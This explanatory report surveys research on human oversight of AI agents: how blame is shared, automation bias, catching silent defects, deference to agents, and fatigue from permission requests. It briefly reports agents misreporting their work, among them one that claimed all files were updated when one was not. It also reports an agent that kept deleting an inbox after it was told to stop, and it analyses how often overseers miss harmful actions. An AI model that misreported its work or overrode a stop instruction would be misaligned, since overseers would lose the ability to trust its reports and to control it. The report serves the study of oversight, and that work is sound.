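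The last part of the experiment tested whether jurors change their findings to get a particular financial result. Some states give victims nothing if they bear half or more of the fault, and some make a defendant who bears more than half liable for all the damages. The researchers taught most participants a rule like these and showed them how their fault percentages would translate into money. Only ten of 258 judgements then crossed the threshold, compared with three of 131 among participants who learned rules without a threshold.

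Participants who moved a party's share of the blame across the liability threshold never mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, just enough to make it liable for everything. This participant assumed the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the story included no such promise. Another lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

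Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a careless company and a careless user have both contributed to a harm, the victim should be able to collect the full compensation from either. The company would then have to pay even if jurors had moved blame from the AI to a user with no money. This wouldn't help if jurors had moved the AI's share of the blame to the victim.

Lawmakers have started to settle such questions in advance. Under a 2026 Colorado law that Nguyen and colleagues describe, courts divide liability for discrimination between the developer of a decision-making system and the company that uses it, according to how much each was at fault. The law could apply to the screening agent. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and will make producers liable for defective systems released on or after 9 December 2026, even if the producers weren't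 negligent.

### Two fatal crashes

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. According to Awad and colleagues, the car detected the need to brake a few seconds before the crash but did not brake, and the backup driver braked too late. A county prosecutor declined to bring criminal charges against Uber. The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

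This matches the experiments in which both drivers fail and the human gets more blame. But prosecutors would have found it easier to charge a distracted driver than a company, so one conviction is weak evidence of how the public divides blame. Some people in Arizona did blame the technology. Feier and colleagues report that residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with the crash. They connect this with what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, where people want to punish someone for harm caused by a machine but can't find anyone who deserves it.

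By contrast, an American jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025 for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In April 2019, George McGee drove a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

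The jury held the driver mainly responsible. Michigan Public (2025) reported that it still ordered Tesla to pay $43 million of the $129 million compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The division of fault resembles the findings of Awad and colleagues, but the amount Tesla was ordered to pay looks like a severe judgement on the company. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Gabriel Lima and others in which survey respondents similarly held both users and developers responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

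Tesla may still avoid paying. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but the company appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't face such an award when the jury mainly blamed the driver. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla says a pretrial agreement already sets such a limit and would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is calculated from the full $129 million in compensation, which would leave the award unchanged.

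### Doctors who follow or overrule an AI

An overseer who expects blame for disagreeing with a machine has a reason to agree with it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether doctors face such blame by asking 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed. An AI had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice.

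When the AI recommended the standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for following the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended the unusual treatment, participants were not similarly lenient toward doctors who rejected it and gave the standard one. A doctor worried about being sued would therefore have little to gain from overruling the AI, even to give the standard treatment.

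These judgements were about a single written case, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and debate the verdict. If managers face the same reactions, a manager who overrules the screening agent and hires someone unsuitable may get more blame than one who accepts the agent's unsuitable choice. An employer who wants managers to correct the agent would then have to protect those whose corrections turn out badly.

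### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict disappears once we look at whom each experiment compared.

| Experiment | Comparison | Who got more blame or responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Someone whose machine failed, and someone whose own work failed | The one whose own work failed |
| Dong and Bocian | Oneself and another person, both following an AI's selfish advice | The other person |
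| Awad and colleagues | A human and a machine that both made mistakes | The human, in most of the studies |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | An employee working with an AI, and one working with a colleague | The one working with an AI |
| Carro and Lagnado | A human and an AI doing the same thing | The human |

All five could be true of the same manager. Suppose observers give the manager 80 points of blame for rejecting the young women personally, 60 if an agent did it and 50 if a human assistant did it, and give the agent 40. Using the agent then reduces the manager's blame, but the manager is still blamed more than the agent and more than a manager who used a human assistant. It would be accurate to report either that using AI reduces a manager's blame or that managers take the blame for AI.

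Studies still disagree about whether people blame someone more for a machine partner's failure than for a human partner's. Nyilasy and colleagues found that they do. Feier and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite, and they cite research by Daniel Shank and others in which people found less fault with humans who monitored an AI than with humans in all-human teams. One possible reason is that the bank employees were still working on the loans and might have caught the error, whereas the puzzle-solvers had handed over the task completely. In the path model's terms, the employees had more capacity to prevent the harm. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying only whether the person could still intervene.

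It also matters who judges. Nyilasy and colleagues had some participants judge an employee called Jo and others imagine being the employee:

| Whose responsibility | Working with an AI | Working with a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Jo's | 64 | 55 |
| The participant's own | 56 | 45 |

Participants gave themselves about 8 points less than Jo when the partner was an AI, and about 10 points less when it was a colleague. People judge themselves more leniently than others, as Dong and Bocian found, but in this experiment they were no more lenient on themselves when the partner was an AI. When an AI screens job applicants, the manager and the rejected applicants will probably disagree about how much the manager is to blame, as they probably would if a human assistant had done the screening.

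Finally, whom participants blame depends on which parties they can choose from. In three of the four experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants could only divide responsibility between the employee and the partner, although the bank had put them together and some company had supplied the AI. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer, participants blamed the user less, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed the AI, some participants blamed the user or the victim more. Participants might have held the bank employees much less responsible if the bank had been an option. An employer that investigates the missing young women by asking only whether the manager or the agent was at fault will therefore probably blame the manager too much.

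## Whether people notice an AI agent's mistakes

A manager can correct the screening agent's mistakes only after noticing them. People usually notice when an agent's work visibly fails, such as when a program it wrote fails its tests. They are much worse at noticing mistakes in work that looks finished, and they often feel just as confident about it.

The experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues had more often experienced the kinds of failure they considered easy to notice (a rank correlation of 0.46), possibly because they had not noticed other failures. One Reddit user in the same research found out only later that an agent had updated 14 of 15 files but reported updating them all.

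### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists first studied these problems with simulated aircraft. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had participants steer and manage fuel while an automated system watched for faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the participants then had to notice it themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and kept changing for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system noticed far fewer of its failures than the others did.

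Participants whose only task was to watch for faults noticed them well, however consistent the system was. Complacency therefore seems to come from how people divide their attention between tasks. If a system has worked steadily for a while, it makes sense to give more attention to the work that still needs doing. A hiring manager with a full inbox is in a similar position to the participants who also had to steer.

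*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. The computer was usually right. People who had it missed more events than people who had only the instruments, because they tended not to notice an event unless the computer alerted them to it. The researchers called these misses errors of omission. People also made errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

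A manager could make both kinds of error with the screening agent. If the agent normally flags doubtful qualifications but misses a forged degree, a manager who doesn't check the degree makes an error of omission. If the agent reports that an applicant has no driving licence, and the manager rejects her even though the page in front of them lists one, the manager makes an error of commission. More time might help the manager catch the forged degree, but they had already seen the information they needed to avoid the licence error.

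### Why rare mistakes are hard to catch

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. An overseer who stops 40% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones catches 8 harmful actions, misses 12 and raises 49 false alarms. The overseer may have missed the 12 because they looked harmless, or because they looked a little suspicious but not enough to justify an interruption.

Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each action gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is, and that the overseer stops every action above some threshold. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but the impressions overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, then:

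*d′* = *z*(share of harmful actions stopped) − *z*(share of harmless actions stopped)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For 40% it is −0.25 and for 5% it is −1.64, so the overseer's sensitivity is about 1.4. An overseer who couldn't tell harmful actions from harmless ones at all would have a sensitivity of zero.

An overseer can catch more harmful actions without getting better at recognising them, by stopping actions on weaker suspicion. With the same ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, an overseer who stops 20% of harmless actions will stop about 71% of harmful ones.

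| Overseer | Harmful actions caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to interrupt (sensitivity 1.4) | 8 | 49 | 14% |
| Quick to interrupt (sensitivity 1.4) | 14 | 196 | 7% |
| Reluctant to interrupt, but better at recognising harm (sensitivity 2.5) | 16 | 49 | 25% |

People who interrupt an agent more readily catch about six more harmful actions but raise 147 more false alarms, or roughly 24 for each extra catch. If a false alarm wastes five minutes, each extra catch takes two hours, which is worthwhile only if the harm is serious. People can avoid this trade-off by getting better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but that requires better information or more skill, which they don't gain from being told to be vigilant.

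Most alarms in the example are false because harmful actions are rare. With 20 harmful actions in 1,000, only one in seven of the reluctant overseer's alarms is real. If 200 were harmful, the same overseer would catch 80 and raise 40 false alarms, so two alarms in three would be real. An overseer who keeps stopping the agent unnecessarily has good reason to raise the threshold for stopping it, and will then miss more harmful actions.

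Employers could easily make this worse by rewarding overseers for accuracy. Someone who approves all 1,000 actions without looking judges 98% of them correctly, compared with 93.9% for the reluctant overseer.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* that people looking for a target were more likely to miss it when it seldom appeared. The calculation above may therefore be too optimistic about agents that rarely make mistakes. It also assumes that the overseer looks at every action, which a complacent overseer doesn't do.

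### Thirty-six programmers and their silent defects

The 40% in the example is close to the rate that Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues found in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They had 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that failed the automatic checks, and one with a "silent" defect that passed them. The order varied between participants. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in a program, but were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

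In one task, the program had to add up a club member's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's version ignored refunds. Neither the example supplied with the task nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen it at once, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). They then rated how confident they were that the program met all its requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed the defect, they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second), so it was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed it.

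Most participants did check the agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

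Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, such as by reading and editing the code directly. When they missed a defect, it was most often because they had checked something irrelevant to it. In 23 tasks, participants only did things like rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to "check" its work without saying what might be wrong. In five others, evidence of the defect was on the screen but they didn't recognise it.

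People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they check its work. Participants often treated a passing test as proof that the program was right, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that experienced developers described the same shortcut at work. A passing test proves only that the program handles what somebody thought to test. Similarly, a manager who confirms that every applicant on an agent's shortlist is qualified can't tell from that check whether the agent rejected other qualified applicants.

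Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher, out of 5, for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, because people who generally claimed to be thorough were not reliably more thorough than others.

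They also spent much longer on the tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8). Repairing a defect takes time too, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have revealed the others. Gaze and heart-rate measurements didn't reliably distinguish people who found defects from people who missed them, so an employer probably can't solve the problem by tracking the overseer's gaze.

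### What a visible failure does to later checking

Several participants said that a failure had made them more suspicious. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a program that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had worked on one correct program in between.

If one good result removes a person's suspicion, people overseeing a reliable agent will rarely be alert. But the evidence that suspicion fades this quickly is weak, as Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge. The 11 tasks came from six people, and the difference would arise by chance about one time in 20, though it remained after adjusting for the difficulty of each task.

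Fading alertness also doesn't explain why the rate fell as low as 9%. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in each round fixed about 39% of the silent defects. If a failure raised alertness and the effect then faded, the rate should have risen to about 50% and fallen back to about 39%. Bad luck or something particular to those six people probably contributed to the lower figure. The modest rise from 39% to 50% could also be chance.

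Feedback helped more. After the first round, participants saw which of their programs had been right, and in the second they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to do additional checks, which over 90% did in both rounds, but more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of this improvement. Their confidence when they missed a defect hardly changed.

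The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of those in the refund task and 8% of those in the hardest one. People might check more carefully at work, where more can depend on the result, and one participant admitted to checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes. But every third program had a silent defect and participants knew somebody was recording them, which should have made them more alert than someone whose agent makes one mistake a week.

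### Does expertise help?

Programming skill seems to help people notice defects, but experience with agents doesn't. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. The groups were small, but the pattern makes sense, because a programmer who knows how refunds can go wrong knows what to test, while people who use an agent every day mostly learn how to get work out of it.

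In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals think aloud while using an agent on a harder task. The participants included designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task that a large American company had used to hire data scientists. The instructions stated that the data didn't record who had left.

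The researchers had tried the task beforehand and knew that the agent would make up for this with a circular method. It would use information such as employees' working patterns to invent a label for those likely to leave, then use the same information to predict that label. Such a model scores over 90% but provides no information about who will leave. A screening agent could do the same by defining promising applicants as those without employment gaps, then reporting that gaps are an excellent predictor of who isn't promising.

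Of the 20 participants, 15 got as far as a trained model, and 11 of those submitted work with this flaw. Experts more often broke the problem into parts, questioned the agent's assumptions and steered it. Novices delegated more of the important decisions and struggled to evaluate the results. Participants who delegated more got further through the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution.

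An employer who saw only the finished work might therefore prefer the novices, who completed more. The time limit contributed to this. Applicants for the job originally had several days, and an expert with a whole day might have finished and got it right. Ma and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses, because 20 people are too few to separate the effect of expertise from other differences between designers and data scientists.

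Participants who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied and found the task less demanding, but their work was no better. Their stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed.

Experts don't necessarily hand over less work. In the 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, the agent did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, perhaps because they gave better instructions. An expert can hand over a large piece of work and still know which part to check, which would reconcile the Anthropic result with the findings of Ma and colleagues, but this can't be confirmed from the logs.

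### Following an agent when neither choice is wrong

The programs in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were either right or wrong, but experts also make many choices between two defensible options. An agent can influence these choices without making a mistake. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured this influence in a randomised trial for Anthropic with 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data.

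The participants spent about an hour with Claude Code evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They then recommended whether to extend the programme to more farms or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices they had to make on the way:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per dollar of operating costs | Crop yield per hectare |
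| How to compare farms | Compare results, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much results changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | By how much they produce | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the programme | Extend it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, but participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

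On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it about half the time, because coin flips determined which option it favoured. The 86% figure is what we would expect if the agent settled 72% of the decisions and participants made the other 28% independently, agreeing with it by chance in half of those. The agent's preference also made participants 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken.

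The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favoured it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. Someone who has agreed to measure yield per hectare, on the farms where the programme looks best, will probably recommend extending the programme without further persuasion. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations using only the sides the agent had favoured, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. They did this analysis after the fact, so another trial would have to confirm it.

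When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, so they weren't confused about what they had done.

None of this is over-reliance in the usual sense, because the agent's advice wasn't wrong. A programmer who hands in a program that ignores refunds has failed at the task, and testing the program can prove it. But an analyst who measures yield per hectare has done nothing wrong, and may have chosen that measure because the agent argued for it well. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that the trial can't show whether people were persuaded or just went along with the agent. People also adopt arguments from colleagues and textbooks, and often forget the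 source.

The harm comes from many people deferring to the same agent. Suppose 1,000 managers each have to choose between two equally good applicants, one with more experience and one with better qualifications. Without an agent, they might split evenly. If they all use an agent that favours experience, and follow it as often as the analysts did, 860 will choose the experienced applicant, and applicants with better qualifications will lose about six times out of seven. Checking each decision for errors wouldn't reveal this, because neither choice is a mistake when the applicants are equally good.

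Deference also weakens the case for having a human decide at all. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who delegate the work still make the important decisions. A regulator reading an analyst's report would assume the same, and would have no reason to think otherwise if the report didn't mention the agent.

The trial compared agents that favoured different options. It didn't compare an agent with a human colleague, so it doesn't show that people defer more to machines. The cooperative was fictional, and an analyst whose reputation depended on the result might have resisted more. According to KIberblick, the researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters little for the 72-point effect on the analytical decisions, which is far too large to come from choosing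 convenient statistics, but it is more of a reason to be cautious about the recommendation.

### Worse deals that seemed just as fair

People can also fail to notice that an agent did a poor job, even when they could compare the result with a better one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave 69 of the company's employees $100 each and had AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Each agent interviewed its owner about what to trade and at what price, then negotiated with the other agents without consulting the owner again. In the market whose deals were carried out with real goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

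Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, a random half of the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and the rest used Claude Opus 4.5, then its best. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

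The employees saw the results of all four markets without knowing which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. The fairness ratings are only partial evidence, because $38 can be a fair price for a broken bike even if somebody else would have paid $65. The rankings are more convincing, since people said directly which results they liked best. But people care about what they bought as well as the price, and a few dollars may not matter much to an Anthropic employee who volunteered for an experiment.

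Even an employee who suspected a bad deal might have tried to fix the wrong thing. Some employees told their agents to negotiate hard, but this had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. The choice of model did affect prices, but employees couldn't see which model their agent used. Outside the experiment, they wouldn't have seen the other three markets either.

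### Getting used to permission requests

Many agents ask the user's permission before they change a file or run a command. These requests should make mistakes easier to notice, because they direct the user's attention to one action at a time. But they can arrive so often that users stop reading them.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software professionals about AI agents' permission requests and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, only 48% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who sometimes turned the requests off, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

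This looks like habituation, where people respond less to a signal the more it recurs without consequence. Psychologists and security researchers have also found habituation to computer security warnings. Deadlines can have a similar effect. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they read none of the agent's code, tested whether it ran, and shipped it.

People still scrutinize some requests more than others. In the survey, 77% said they looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 64% said they did when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention if dangerous requests look dangerous, but an overseer who relaxes whenever a request looks familiar would miss a harmful command that resembles earlier harmless ones.

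People are probably less careful than these answers suggest. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. While 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves to a researcher, described partial understanding or none. The survey's participants were volunteers, many from online communities about software and AI agents, so it can't show how common these habits and beliefs are among other users.

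In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants supervise an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day, which included sorting email and getting to the airport. Some of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. According to Salerno and colleagues, a human had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions that went ahead. Participants may have been less careful because they had no real inbox to protect, but they were unlikely to have tired over only 18 actions. Some may have missed the problem even while paying attention, as did participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), who overlooked small but important errors in a record of an agent's steps.

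Anthropic acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents* that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests. Claude Code users approve 93% of requests, according to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues, and Anthropic has elsewhere reported 97%. Critics of human oversight often treat such numbers as proof that people approve everything without thinking.

Approval rates alone can't prove that. In the example with 1,000 actions, the reluctant overseer stops 57, including 8 of the 20 harmful ones, and approves the other 94%. Somebody who stopped 57 actions at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about one harmful action. To tell these overseers apart, an employer has to know which actions were harmful, and the most reliable way to know is to plant some, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

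## What makes human oversight more effective

If managers catch only six of 40 mistakes planted in an agent's work, their employer will want to know what would help. Researchers and vendors have suggested better explanations, screens that make people think before they approve, more accountability, training, and fewer approval requests. A remedy is worth paying for if it helps people catch a larger share of the errors, and if the extra time and false alarms cost less than the errors would have. Many experiments instead measure something easier, such as overseers' confidence, which some remedies raise without helping anyone find more errors.

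### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means being able to change what the system does or what results from it. The hiring manager lacks it if the agent emails the rejections before the manager opens the files, or if the "reverse decision" button only sends a message to an inbox that nobody reads. Instructing the agent may not be enough either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

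Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. A manager who sees only an AI agent's summary of a job application can't tell that the summary leaves out the reason for an employment gap.

People have self-control, in this sense, if they can choose what to do, carry it out and keep their attention on it. The manager may have it in the morning and lose it after reviewing two hundred files. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, so an overseer can fail this condition through no fault of their own.

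Finally, overseers must want to reduce the risk. Someone who used the role to overturn good decisions about applicants of another race would fail, but so can ordinary managers whose duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must both invite the best candidates and check that the AI is fair. If the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look less suitable, the manager has a reason not to correct it.

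Sterz and colleagues argue that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for how they oversee the system. A manager who lacked one of these when the agent rejected a good applicant was therefore not an effective overseer, and blaming them would be unfair, which is Elish's complaint about moral crumple zones. Overseers may sense when they lack these conditions. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than participants who had one.

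These conditions come from conceptual analysis, and an employer can't use them to determine how much of each is enough. They help explain why a sensible remedy can have no effect. For example, a clear explanation is useless to a manager with five seconds to read it. The usual remedies address different conditions, and researchers have tested some of them only on AI that gives advice or on older kinds of automation.

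| Remedy | Condition it should improve | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and action traces | Epistemic access | Advice and agents |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Epistemic access | Advice, and related prompts on AI-written plans |
| Accountability | Self-control and intentions | Advice and cockpit automation |
| Training with errors | Epistemic access and self-control | Industrial automation, and feedback on a coding agent's work |
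| Fewer approval requests | Self-control | A simulated agent |

### Explanations and action traces

Giving overseers more information has mostly failed to improve how they use AI advice. A review called *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists several common approaches as having no effect on whether people rely on AI appropriately, including explanations based on similar examples, explanations based on the factors behind a recommendation, and statements of how uncertain the AI is. In an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's wrong recommendations 60.6% of the time when it was transparent and 51.3% when it wasn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

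Explanations can help when they make an AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For example, if an agent quotes the line of a CV that mentions a driving licence, a manager can check it quickly. If the agent says that an applicant lacks leadership potential, the manager has to read the whole file to find out whether that is true.

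Agents usually provide a trace, a record of their plan, reasoning and actions, to explain their work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three small studies of whether people can use a trace to find errors. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and shows its user a description of each action along with screenshots.

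In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. The most common problem, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none got the right answer. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and many looked at it only if the final answer seemed odd.

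The researchers then mocked up three shorter summaries by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a paragraph with links to screenshots as evidence. The third, a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family didn't live in Washington State. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answers were right.

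| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Paragraph with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price at one of them. However, each summary was tested on different tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its tasks were easier.

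For the last study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and participants could click through to the matching screenshot or passage in the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using the new interface for four and the original one for the other four.

Participants who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two correct verdicts out of 48. When participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the original.

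The new interface does not appear to have helped participants catch more errors. The averages published for each kind of verdict imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that accuracy improved only because they raised two fewer false alarms with the new one.

The researchers suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly reported as met also got a tick. A screening agent with the same interface might put a tick beside "assessed all relevant experience" for an applicant whose experience it had misread.

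With so few participants, the faster error finding could be due to chance, and the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. Still, an employer shouldn't adopt such an interface just because managers feel surer of their decisions, since a manager who has missed an error but feels confident has less reason to check again.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People who have already formed an opinion may be harder to mislead. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea and two similar ones with 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

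Some designs showed participants the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others made them choose for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Researchers call interruptions like these cognitive forcing, because they are meant to make people think instead of accepting an answer automatically.

| | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
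|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people still did much better with no AI. Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases participants found the ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with forcing. In 100 questions, forcing would gain about five right answers in the 25 where the AI was wrong and lose about four in the other 75.

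This trade-off gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. If the same rates held for an AI that was wrong in only five cases out of 100, cognitive forcing would gain about one right answer and lose about five. This estimate is rough because the fall from 72% to 67% comes from rounded averages and could be chance. But it suggests reserving cognitive forcing for decisions where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

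Cognitive forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait for each of 400 applications adds up to 3 hours and 20 minutes. Participants found the systems with forcing more complex, and they tended to catch fewer of the AI's errors with the designs they preferred and trusted more. A vendor that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with the least safe one.

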